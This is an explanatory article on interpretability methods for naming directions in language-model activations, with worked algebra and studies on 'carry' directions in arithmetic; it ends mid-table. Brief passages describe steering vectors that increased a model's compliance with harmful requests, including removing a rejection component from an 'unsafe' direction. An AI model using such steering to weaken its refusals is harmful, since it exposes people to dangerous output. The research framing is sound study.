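# Mixed features and the naming of directions in neural network interpretability

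## What does it mean to find a direction and give it a name?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the intermediate results of those steps to explain how the network produces its behaviour. They often report that a direction in the network's internal activity stands for a concept, such as refusal, truthfulness, sentiment or political leaning. They name the direction after the concept, as in "refusal direction", and the name can suggest much more than the experiment established.

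### Activations and directions

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand long. One can treat this list, called the activation, as a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number.

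The residual stream is the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the vector after a given layer as the token's initial encoding plus everything the layers so far have added. Many pieces of information therefore share one vector. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", whose activations hold the facts that the sentence is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum and that the statement concerns a location.

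A direction is a vector of length 1 in this space. The projection of an activation on a direction is a number that measures how far the activation extends that way. It equals the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries. In two dimensions, the activation (3, 4) has a projection of 3 on the direction (1, 0) and a projection of 5 on the direction (0.6, 0.8). The overlap of the two directions, which is the cosine of the angle between them, is 0.6. So if the activation moves one unit along (1, 0), its projection on (0.6, 0.8) rises by 0.6. A researcher who watches only the second direction cannot tell from this rise which way the activation moved.

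### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the conjecture that concepts correspond to directions, so that the projection onto the right direction measures how strongly a concept is present. The geometry alone doesn't guarantee that a direction means anything. The hypothesis grew out of work on word vectors, where "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised it in its present form and gave a reason to expect it to hold. A typical layer begins with a linear operation, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept stored along a direction in one step, while a concept stored in a more complicated way would take several.

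The claim that concepts have directions comes in a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, every concept a network uses has its own direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list counterexamples in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*: some language models place the days of the week on a circle, and others place the numbers of a two-digit addition on a spiral. The weak version, that some concepts have directions, has plenty of support but is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a concept without a direction was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues conclude that such a claim is testable only once it specifies the model, the place in the model, the concept and the set of inputs.

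The choice of concept alone can decide the result. In one study of a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers that tried to read from its activations whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Relabelling the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, raised accuracy to 99 per cent.

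### How researchers find a direction

The simplest method is the difference in means. The researcher collects activations on examples with the concept and examples without it, averages each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The resulting direction includes every average difference between the two sets.

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, adds a constant and outputs "yes" if the total is positive. Training adjusts the weights to make the outputs match the labels. The weights form a vector, which researchers often take as the direction of the labeled concept.

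*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts from a hypothesis about the steps of a network's computation. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, and rotates both activations into a new set of axes. The researcher then replaces some of the base's coordinates with the source's, undoes the rotation, and continues the base run. An optimiser adjusts the rotation to make the output change as the hypothesis predicts. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. If the swap covers a single axis, DAS yields a direction.

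Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) without choosing a concept first. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, where each feature has its own direction. The researcher then looks at which inputs activate a feature, or at what happens when they steer with it, and proposes a name. With difference in means, probes and DAS, the researcher picks the concept first and then uses the method to find a matching direction. These methods nearly always return a direction, whether or not the network represents the concept.

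### How they test it

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the network runs. If the output then shifts towards the concept, the direction has at least some influence on it.

Projecting out a direction subtracts from each activation its own projection along that direction, which leaves a projection of zero. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns that two directions of equal length can produce edits of very different size. In the example above, projecting (1, 0) out of the activation (3, 4) removes 3 units, while projecting out (0.6, 0.8) removes 5 and leaves (0, 0). A larger effect from the second edit would therefore be weak evidence that the second direction mattered more.

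Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. To find where a model handles the landmark in "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda would run the model on "The Louvre is in", save the activations, and paste some of them into the Colosseum run to see whether the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". One can also paste only the projection on a single direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Either way, the result concerns the difference between the two prompts. Both are English sentences about a landmark, so the experiment doesn't show how the model stores the fact that a prompt is in English or that it is about a landmark.

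### Polysemantic neurons, superposition and mixed directions

In some parts of a transformer, a nonlinear function acts on each entry of the vector separately. This makes the individual entries, called neurons, natural units to study. Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity.

Superposition is a proposed explanation of polysemanticity. A space of n dimensions has only n perpendicular directions, but the number of directions that are almost perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions, although the features interfere with one another because each active feature also produces a small projection on the others. This interference is low when few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network with five features and two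 dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a cosine similarity of about 0.31. For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues cite work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own.

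A direction can be mixed entirely because of the researcher's procedure. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, imagine a collection of text in which the French passages are disproportionately about men. A probe trained to detect French from this collection may also put weight on signs of gender, since these improve its predictions. If it does, its direction will lie somewhere between the network's directions for language and gender, even if those are perpendicular and there is no superposition. The mixing can't be detected from the geometry, because the sum of two directions, rescaled to length 1, is a direction like any other. Elhage and colleagues remark that "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture, but they admit that it is hard to give a satisfactory definition of a feature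 that makes this distinction.

A researcher who finds a polysemantic neuron looks for better directions in the same activations, but one who finds a mixed direction has to change the examples or the method that produced it.

### The carry in column addition

It is hard to tell whether a direction mixes concepts when the concept is as loosely defined as truthfulness or happiness. Arithmetic is a cleaner test case. To add 48 + 35 in columns, we first add the units, 8 + 5 = 13, then write 3 and carry 1 to the tens column. The digits in the tens column sum to 4 + 3 = 7, and adding the carry gives the result digit 8, so the answer is 83.

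The tens column of 48 + 35 involves three quantities: the column sum (7), the incoming carry (1) and the result digit (8). We can compute the correct value of each for any pair of numbers, so we can predict what an intervention should do. Switching off the carry should change the 8 to a 7 and leave the 3 alone, so that the network answers 73. An answer of 72 would mean that the intervention had also changed something else, and 84 would mean that it had changed something else instead.

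The same example shows why a carry is hard to isolate. The result digit is the last digit of the column sum plus the carry. If the carry changes, the column sum or the result digit must also change, so no two correctly solved sums can differ in the carry alone. Compare 48 + 35 = 83 with 41 + 35 = 76. The tens column sum is 7 in both, but the carry, the result digit, the units digit of the answer and one digit of the input all differ. A direction found from this contrast could reflect any of these differences. A given network also may not compute a carry at all. It might reach 83 by a method that isn't taught in schools, and the spiral of numbers mentioned above is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

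### What a name can claim

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a network that adds and publishes it as "the carry direction". The phrase can stand for at least five claims:

1. The carry can be read from this direction.
2. Moving activations along it changes the output.
3. The network uses it for the carry.
4. It carries nothing else.
5. It is the only such direction.

Each piece of evidence may support only some of these claims. High probe accuracy supports the claim that the carry can be read, for the kind of sums tested, but does not show that later layers read it. Lee and colleagues treat the claim that a representation forms and the claim that the model uses it as logically distinct, and experiments have found evidence for each without the other. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts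 of the activations that belonged to the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar split within single probes on language models. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

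Steering and patching provide evidence about the second claim. The third also requires showing that the output changed because the intervention changed the carry. A vector that only makes the network more likely to write 7 in the tens place would also turn 83 into 73.

Even an intervention designed around a specific concept can mislead here. Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence entails another, where the two sentences differed by only one word. DAS found a part of the activations that behaved in every swap like a variable for "the first word entails the second", as "dog" entails "mammal". Closer analysis showed that this part could be split into two pieces, which held the identities of the two words. The model had stored both words there but had not yet computed whether one entailed the other. "Entailment representation" would have been the wrong name,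 and the swaps alone did not show this.

The fourth claim requires knowing what else changes. One of Park and colleagues' definitions of linear representation requires that adding the vector change the concept in question without changing other concepts. Many published vectors would probably not meet this requirement. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases from earlier work, a "happiness" vector that also made a model comply with harmful requests, and a feature for awareness of gender bias that made age bias worse. Both had the effects their names suggest, but measuring only happiness or gender bias would not have revealed their other effects.

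Claims that a direction is unique have the least support. Barez and colleagues point out, for example, that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only structure that does so, and may not capture all of how the model represents refusal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that when a method returns a subspace of several dimensions, the evidence cannot justify a label on any one axis, because rotating the axes within that subspace leaves the evidence unchanged. Similarly, a network that adds numbers might represent the carry along one direction in an early layer and another in a later layer. A successful experiment on either direction would support, at most, the claim that it represents the carry, not that it is the only direction that does.

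## Why does a direction found from one contrast often contain several concepts?

The difference in means is the easiest case in which to see how the mixing arises, because it follows from a few lines of algebra. Suppose the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly for some list of concepts, so that every activation h is a sum:

h = b + z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₙvₙ

Here b is a fixed starting point, vᵢ is the direction of concept i, with length 1, and zᵢ is a number that measures how strongly the example at hand has concept i. Let A be the set of examples with the intended concept and B the set without it. The average activation in A is b plus each vᵢ times the average zᵢ in A, and the same goes for B. Subtracting one average from the other cancels b and leaves:

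d = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + gₙvₙ, where gᵢ = (average zᵢ in A) − (average zᵢ in B)

We call gᵢ the gap of concept i. A concept that is equally strong in both sets has a gap of zero and does not contribute to the direction, however prominent it is in the text. Every other concept contributes, whether or not the researcher thought of it.

### A worked example

Imagine a researcher who wants a direction for politeness and compares polite emails with rude ones. The polite emails also happen to be more formal and longer. Let the three directions be perpendicular and the gaps be 1 for politeness, 0.8 for formality and 0.5 for length. The squared length of d is then 1² + 0.8² + 0.5² = 1.89, so its length is about 1.37. The overlap of d with the politeness direction is 1/1.37 = 0.73. Politeness supplies 1/1.89, or 53 per cent, of the squared length, while formality supplies 34 per cent and length 13 per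 cent. (The shares add up to 100 only because the directions are perpendicular.)

If the researcher rescales d to length 1 and steers with it, each unit of steering raises politeness by 0.73, formality by 0.58 and length by 0.36.

Many concepts with small gaps can together contribute a lot. Twenty perpendicular concepts with a gap of 0.2 each would add 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 to the squared length, nearly as much as formality and length together, though each would look minor on its own.

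### Where the gaps come from

Some unintended differences between the contrasted examples are systematic. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length as things that a simple difference of means can pick up, and warns that imbalances may remain even after the data have been balanced. Other differences reflect correlations in the world. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes an experiment by Erogullari and colleagues on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties both occur almost exclusively on men. The directions that classifiers learned for "beard" and "necktie" were nearly the same, and steering an image generator along "necktie" also produced moustaches. The answer format can also introduce a difference. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines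 a case in which nearly all of a model's failures on a task consist of the same wrong label.

Other gaps arise by chance from sampling. Suppose each set has 50 examples, and a hundred irrelevant, perpendicular concepts vary independently from example to example with a standard deviation of 0.3. The typical gap in each irrelevant concept is then 0.3 × √(2/50) = 0.06. Together, these gaps add about 0.36 to the direction's squared length. If the intended concept has a gap of 1, this lowers the direction's overlap with it from 1 to 0.86. With 5,000 examples per set, the overlap would be above 0.99. More data therefore shrinks accidental gaps but not systematic ones, so the polite emails would still be longer even in a sample of a million.

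The usual remedy is to compare matched pairs. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, give the derivation above for a single pair. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the difference between two activations depends only on the concepts that changed between the two texts. In their example, a description of a pretty, pink, matte frame becomes one of an ugly, grey, metallic frame. Both objects are round frames, so shape and object type cancel. Appearance, colour and texture all change, so the difference is the sum of their vectors.

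Closely matched prompts can still produce replies that differ in more than one concept. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, looked for an honesty direction using 50 scenarios in which a model has made a specific mistake and a user asks about it. The honest and dishonest system prompts were identical except for a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. But they took the activations from the replies, and an honest reply in such a scenario also admits fault, so the two sets of replies differ in both honesty and admission of fault. The direction later raised the model's scores on a general honesty benchmark, so it probably doesn't represent admission of fault alone, but the scores don't show how much of the direction does.

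### Concepts tied by logic

With emails, one could in principle find or write polite ones that are short and informal. In arithmetic, some of the unwanted differences can't be removed even in principle, because the intermediate values determine one another. In any column of an addition:

result digit = (column sum + carry) mod 10

where "mod 10" means that only the last digit counts. This is why no two problems can differ in the carry alone. Four problems that cross a carry of 0 or 1 with a tens digit of 7 or 8 make this concrete:

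| Problem | Carry into the tens | Column sum of the tens | Result digit of the tens | Units digit of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 + 35 = 77 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 52 + 35 = 87 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| 38 + 35 = 73 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 48 + 35 = 83 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Leave the units aside for a moment, and suppose a network represents these quantities additively. Let C be the change in the activation when the carry goes from 0 to 1, S the change when the column sum rises by one, and R the change when the result digit rises by one. Comparing each of the other problems with 42 + 35 gives:

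- 48 + 35 differs from it by C + R,
- 38 + 35 differs from it by C − S,
- 52 + 35 differs from it by S + R.

Only two of the three equations for C, S and R are independent, because C + R is the sum of C − S and S + R. Adding any vector to C and S and subtracting it from R leaves all three differences unchanged. The four activations therefore do not determine C, even if there is no noise and the additive assumption holds exactly.

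Averaging over the table removes the result digit from the contrast but not the column sum. The result digits are 7 and 8 both for the two problems with a carry and for the two without, so R cancels. The column sums average 6.5 with the carry and 7.5 without it, so the difference in means is C − S, a carry direction minus a column-sum direction.

### What balanced averages can and cannot do

The leftover S disappears if the researcher averages over problems in which all ten result digits are equally common. Without a carry, the last digit of the column sum equals the result digit, so it takes each value from 0 to 9 equally often. With a carry, it is one less than the result digit, or 9 when the result digit is 0, so it still takes each of the ten values equally often. Its average is therefore the same with and without a carry. So is the average of any code that depends only on this digit,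 including the circular and spiral arrangements found in some networks. Of the three quantities in the identity, only the carry still differs on average, which no single pair of problems can achieve.

It can't do everything, because a fourth quantity is involved. The column also sends a carry of its own to the left, and without the "mod 10" the identity reads:

column sum + incoming carry = result digit + 10 × outgoing carry

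If we average both sides within each set and subtract, the gaps between the averages must satisfy the same equation. The incoming carry has a gap of 1, by design. If the result digit and the full sum of the column's two digits (0 to 18, not just its last digit) both have a gap of 0, the outgoing carry must have a gap of 0.1. Random digits behave this way. *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (Diaconis and Fulman, 2008) presents a formula, due to John Holte, for the probability that one carry follows another. For two random decimal numbers, the formula gives a 45 per cent chance of an outgoing carry after an incoming 0 and a 55 per cent chance after an incoming 1. The difference of 10 percentage points comes from columns whose digits sum to 9, where an incoming carry raises the total to 10.

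Selecting different problems only moves this imbalance to another quantity. If the problems are chosen so that the outgoing carry is equally common in both sets, the full column sum is one lower, on average, in the set with the carry. Discarding the columns that sum to 9 balances the column sum and the outgoing carry but leaves a gap of 1 in the result digit. Accepting the gap of 0.1 in the outgoing carry is probably the mildest choice. If a network represented the two carries with equal strength along perpendicular directions, the overlap with the intended direction would still be 0.995. A given network may not represent them with equal strength, so the outgoing carry still needs to be measured.

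More data does not always separate the concepts. Joshi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a method trained on pairs that differ in several unknown concepts can recover the vector of each. One condition is that no two concepts always change together. The four quantities in column addition meet it, since for any two of them there is a pair of problems in which one changes and the other doesn't. But the proof also requires the changes to span as many dimensions as there are concepts. One equation links the four quantities, so their changes span only three dimensions and the guarantee does not apply. It could apply if the network encoded only some of the four, or if the researcher measured activations on sums with wrong intermediate values, which need not satisfy the equation.

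The units column leaves much larger gaps. When an addition begins there, the carry into the tens is 1 exactly when the two units digits add up to 10 or more. If the units digits are random, each averages 6.3 in problems with a carry and 3.0 in problems without one. The units digit of the answer averages 2.7 with a carry and 6.0 without. No choice of problems can equalise the sum of the two units digits, because it is always at least 10 with a carry and at most 9 without. A "carry direction" found from such problems might therefore be a direction for large units digits. How serious this is depends on which activations are used, since the activation at the position where the network is about to write the tens digit may or may not still hold the units digits. The experiments on trained networks have to deal with this problem.

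### Why a probe gives a different direction

A linear probe trained on the same two sets will usually give a different direction from the difference in means. The difference in means depends only on the two averages, but a probe has to separate individual examples, so its weights also depend on how widely the examples scatter around those averages.

The standard formula for this is the Fisher discriminant, w = Σ⁻¹d, where d is again the difference in means and Σ is the within-class covariance, a table of how much activations within a class vary in each direction and how those variations correlate. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ shrinks the weight on directions where examples vary widely. In the polite emails example, suppose the sets differ only in politeness (gap 1) and formality (gap 0.8), so that their difference in means has an overlap of 0.78 with politeness. If the variance within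 each set is 1 for politeness and 4 for formality, the probe's weights are 1/1 and 0.8/4, or 1 and 0.2, and the overlap with politeness rises to 0.98. If the variance is instead 4 for politeness and 0.25 for formality, the weights are 0.25 and 3.2, and the overlap falls to 0.08. The second probe would classify the emails very well, but mostly by their formality. A probe can therefore overlap more or less with the intended concept than the difference in means does, depending on which concept varies less within each set.

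A probe can also put weight on something that doesn't differ between the sets. Suppose one entry of the activation holds the concept plus some noise, and another entry holds only the same noise. The difference in means is (1, 0), which matches the concept's direction. The best probe subtracts the noise, so its weights are proportional to (1, −1), and their cosine similarity with the concept's direction is 0.71. Neuroscientists met this problem when they tried to interpret classifier weights as brain maps. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014) pointed out that a classifier may give sizeable weights to measurement channels whose activity is independent of the brain process under study. The weights are used to read the concept out of the activation, and they can be quite different from the change the concept makes to the activation.

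*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) used this argument to recommend differences in means over logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe. It reported that differences in means classified about as well and had more influence on the model's output. A post by the research group EleutherAI argued on theoretical grounds that, for a concept with two values, moving along the difference in means is the best choice in the worst case.

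Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions rather than just the two ends. They added a constant λ to the variance in every direction before inverting, so that w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹d. When λ is small, the scatter strongly affects the result, which approaches the difference in means as λ grows. They computed 14 such directions for truthfulness, using questions with true and false answers, and for sentiment, using restaurant and business reviews. They did this in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

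A strong enough push along almost any direction will change a model's output, so directions need to be compared on a common scale. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each intervention altered the model's next-word predictions on 200 neutral sentences, then compared the directions at strengths that produced the same small side effect. The intended effect was a rise in the likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one for truthfulness, and a shift from negative to positive words for sentiment.

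In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for probing was not the best for steering. Probing worked best where λ was about as large as the average variance. At that setting, a random example with the concept scored higher than a random one without it 96 to 98 per cent of the time, against 60 to 89 per cent for the difference in means. Steering worked best with directions much closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, steering along the best probing direction had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering along the difference in means. The reason seems to be mostly geometric. The overlap between the probing direction and the difference in means was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong along the probing direction. A prediction from these two facts alone reproduced the shape of the steering curves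 well. It assumed that only the part of the push along the difference in means has any effect.

The results for sentiment were less clear. The best probe steered about as well as the difference in means, and directions between the two steered 27 to 56 per cent better. But the probe was used on whole passages of reviews, while the steering was done on short prompts. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the intermediate directions lost their advantage in two of the models and kept a smaller one in the third, but the best probe and the best steering direction still differed.

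This comparison doesn't show that the difference in means is the purer direction. Its measure of side effects is a single number for disruption on neutral text, which doesn't measure whether the truthfulness vector also changed, for example, how cautious or formal the answers were. A mixed direction could do very well in this comparison if all its components helped to raise the likelihood of the true answers. The difference in means may also contain something irrelevant, since in Gemma a large component of it helped neither to separate the examples nor to steer the model.

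A probe and a difference in means sometimes give similar directions. Herbster and colleagues took their honesty direction from a logistic regression and found it closely aligned with the difference in means at every layer, as was a similar direction for compassion. This may be because they had few examples relative to the thousands of dimensions in an activation, so the classifier could learn little about the scatter. Sadeghi and Becker's results concern directions computed from a formula, and a probe trained on few examples by the usual step-by-step optimisation can find a different direction. Agreement between a probe and a difference in means doesn't independently confirm a direction's name, because both come from the same examples and a concept that differs between the sets will tend to affect both.

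### Taking an "unsafe" direction apart

If a direction is a sum, one can try to recover its terms by feeding it to an existing sparse autoencoder (SAE) and seeing which features it activates. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) examines why this can mislead. One reason is that a difference between activations includes concepts that became weaker as well as those that became stronger, but an ordinary SAE learns to rebuild activations by adding features in positive amounts, which cannot express a decrease.

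Hiramatsu and colleagues therefore trained an SAE on the differences between activations. They collected the activations at every token of the replies in a "positive" and a "negative" dataset and matched each positive activation with the most similar negative one in the same batch. Subtracting one from the other should cancel much of what the two tokens share, such as the identity of the word. The SAE then learned to represent each difference as a positive combination of vectors from a set of 16, using about four at a time. A decrease can have its own vector.

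To name the 16 vectors, Hiramatsu and colleagues used each one to steer a model's replies to a set of ordinary instructions. A second language model, GPT-5.4, compared the steered replies with the normal ones and described what had changed. The researchers then used further rounds of automated judging to discard vectors that were unrelated to the positive dataset, did not reliably have the described effect, or duplicated others.

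They applied this to two contrasts in two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, at two layers of each model. The first contrast compared biomedical questions and answers (PubMedQA) with general instructions (Alpaca). It gave parts with labels such as cell signalling, disease, medical treatment and talk of research findings. The second compared the most harmful grade with the safe grade in PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts and replies graded by harmfulness. The difference in means for this contrast would usually be called the "unsafe" direction. Its parts included hacking, explosives, human trafficking, disinformation and emotional manipulation. A critic could say that these are all varieties of unsafe content, so the name still fits.

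That reply doesn't work for another group of parts, which the judges found in both models and at both layers. These parts made the model reject the request, for instance by calling it illegal or leaving out the requested details. The "unsafe" direction therefore included a push away from unsafe behaviour. According to the derivation above, this can happen if replies in the harmful set mention illegality more often than replies in the safe set, because the concept then has a positive gap and enters the average along with the rest.

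This affected steering. In three of the four combinations of model and layer, adding the whole "unsafe" vector did not increase the model's compliance with harmful requests. Hiramatsu and colleagues then projected a rejection part out of the vector, rescaled the remainder to length 1, and steered again. Compliance rose clearly at the earlier layer of each model, but the change at the later layers was slight or indistinguishable from zero. A repeat with a different random seed gave the same pattern.

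The rise at the earlier layers is good evidence that the vector had contained something that worked against the concept it was named for, although some of the rise may come from the rescaling. In the email example, removing formality and restoring the vector's length would raise the push towards politeness from 0.73 to 0.89 per unit of steering, even if formality had never interfered with politeness. Removing an equally large part unrelated to rejection, and restoring the length in the same way, would show how much of the rise comes from rescaling.

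The name "unsafe" was wrong for another reason at Qwen's earlier layer, where the vector was mostly about cyberattacks. Hiramatsu and colleagues measured how consistent each vector's effects were by steering with it on 128 instructions, having a judge name the most prominent new concept in each reply, and scoring how similar the 128 answers were in meaning. The difference in means scored between 0.14 and 0.24 in seven of the eight cases, while the averages for the separate parts were between 0.29 and 0.55. The eighth case, the "unsafe" vector at Qwen's earlier layer, scored 0.50. The same method and data had produced a broad mixture at one layer and a fairly narrow topic at another, and both would have been labelled "unsafe".

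The parts do add up to something close to the original. When Hiramatsu and colleagues passed the differences in means through the SAE, the output had an average overlap of 0.96 with the input and used between 9 and 14 of the 16 vectors. This does not make the list of parts the correct one, since singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the differences are largest, gave about equally consistent parts with different meanings. For the "unsafe" contrast at Llama's later layer, the SAE gave disruption, manipulation, hacking and explosives, while singular value decomposition left a single part, which the judge described as including the word "online". The number of concepts found in a direction also depends on how finely the analyst chooses to divide it. At Qwen's earlier layer, 7 vectors remained after filtering when the SAE had 16, and 33 remained when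 it had 128.

Some of the gain in consistency comes from the filtering rather than the SAE. In a control, Hiramatsu and colleagues skipped the SAE, picked 16 of the raw differences at random and filtered them with the same judges. In five of the seven cases where any survived, the survivors were more consistent than the difference in means. But only 13 survived in total, compared with 36 from the SAE, so the SAE contributed candidates that random selection would have missed.

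The labels are the weakest part of the evidence. Language models wrote the descriptions, decided whether the steered replies matched them, and extracted the concepts behind the consistency scores. Hiramatsu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no human labels to check these against and did not measure how often the judges agree with one another. If the judges share a bias, such as detecting subject matter more readily than tone, it will affect every stage. The labels also describe only the effect of adding a vector. For example, one part of the biomedical direction in Llama got the label "Frequent use of the word 'patients'". It could be a preference for the word or a representation of clinical settings that also makes the word more frequent, and the steered replies look the same either way.

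## Has a "carry direction" been shown in large language models?

No study has yet shown a carry direction in a large language model. Researchers can read the carry from the activations of some large language models, and they can make a model write the digit that a different carry would have produced. Three groups have looked for a direction that changes the digit by changing the carry itself, and none has found one that clearly does.

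The studies used different models and sums. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and studied mainly its final layer. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested whether several methods could find the carry when Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B add two numbers of up to two digits. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in Olmo-3-7B, mostly while the model wrote out sums step by step. In a correctly solved sum, the carry can't change without the column sum or the result digit also changing, so each result has to be checked against both.

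### Reading the carry

Qwen3-4B writes an answer from left to right, one digit per token. Wen and colleagues took the activation that produces the fifth digit, at the last of the model's 36 layers. When three numbers are added, the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2, and they chose problems so that the three values were equally common. A linear probe predicted the carry with 96.84 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Other probes on the same activations predicted the last digit of the column sum (98.60 per cent) and the digit the model was about to write (98.81 per cent).

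A probe can score this well even if the network has no separate code for the carry, because the carry follows from other quantities. Rearranging the identity for column addition gives:

incoming carry = result digit + 10 × outgoing carry − column sum

The right-hand side is a weighted sum, which is what a linear probe computes. If the activation held these three quantities as plain magnitudes, a probe could compute the carry from them without error.

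The carry can also usually be predicted from the sum of the digits in the column to the right. Suppose its three digits add up to 14. It receives a carry of 0, 1 or 2, so its total is between 14 and 16 and it must pass on a 1. The digit sum fails to determine the carry only if it ends in 8 or 9, and even then the likelier guess is usually right. With random digits, someone who knew only this sum would get the carry right in about 96 per cent of problems balanced in this way. So the probe did only slightly better than one that had detected only the neighbouring column's sum.

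Such explanations are even harder to rule out for the Olmo probes. Dalton compared two versions of the model, one after fine-tuning on example answers and one after the complete post-training. At the last token of the prompt, probes for the incoming carry were right 71 per cent of the time in the earlier version and 74 per cent in the later one, averaged over layers. Always choosing the more common value would have been right 57 per cent of the time. Two-thirds of the way through the model's written reasoning, accuracy was 57 and 61 per cent, so hardly any signal remained.

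When adding two numbers with random digits, you can guess that there is a carry whenever one of the digits in the column to the right is 5 or more, and you will be right about 75 per cent of the time. The average probe did no better, so it may have detected an operand digit rather than a carry. It probably did not detect the result digit, since probes for that were right only about 23 per cent of the time, slightly below the 25 per cent baseline. But the training sets were small (192 problems for the earlier version and 125 for the later one, with 4,096 numbers in each activation), so low accuracy may mean only that a probe had too few training examples.

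### The carry potential

Wen and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-4B estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry, rather than working with whole-number carries throughout. For a given column, the potential is the digit sum of the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. In one of their examples, the two sums are 14 and 11, so the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

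They assume that the model's estimate contains random, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of the potential, the chance of a carry error is then:

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. With σ = 0.05, a potential of 1.05 or 1.95 gives an error rate of 16 per cent, while a potential of 1.5 gives practically none. The model's mistakes followed this pattern, with peaks near whole numbers and troughs halfway between them, and the formula accounted for 80 per cent of the variation in the error rate. The fitted σ was about 0.05 for three numbers, 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B also made most of their mistakes near whole numbers.

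This is good evidence about behaviour, and it doesn't depend on any probe. But a simpler mechanism would put the mistakes in the same places. A model might use only one or two columns to the right and guess the rest. The columns it left out would matter only when the potential was close to a whole number. The error rates also don't show how the model stores its estimate, or whether it stores it in a single direction.

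### Steering from 4 to 5

Wen and colleagues tested whether the model uses the potential by steering the model's activations. They chose columns whose digits add up to a number ending in 3, which give a 4 if the carry is 1 and a 5 if the carry is 2. They averaged the activations for problems where the model correctly output 4 with a carry of 1, and did the same for problems where it correctly output 5 with a carry of 2. They then added multiples of the direction from the first average to the second to final-layer activations and recorded logit(5) − logit(4), where a logit is the score the model gives a token before choosing one. Adding positive multiples turned 4s into 5s, and adding negative multiples turned 5s into 4s.

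The column sum's last digit is the same in both groups, but the carry and the result digit both go up by one. In the additive model from the previous section, the direction is C + R, the sum of a carry change and a result-digit change. The effect on the logits doesn't show which of the two caused it.

The choice of layer makes this worse. After the final layer, the model only normalises the activation and computes one weighted sum of its entries for each possible token. Every activation in the (5, 5, 2) group gives 5 a higher score than 4, and every activation in the (4, 4, 1) group gives 4 a higher score than 5. The same is true of the two groups' averages, so adding the difference between them always raises the score of 5 relative to 4, and adding a large enough multiple of it must change a 4 into a 5. This would happen even if the activations contained no information about the carry.

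Wen and colleagues also have evidence that points towards the carry. One piece is the size of the push needed to change the output, which they report for four problems:

| Correct digit, output, carry | Carry potential | Push at which the output changes |
|---|---|---|
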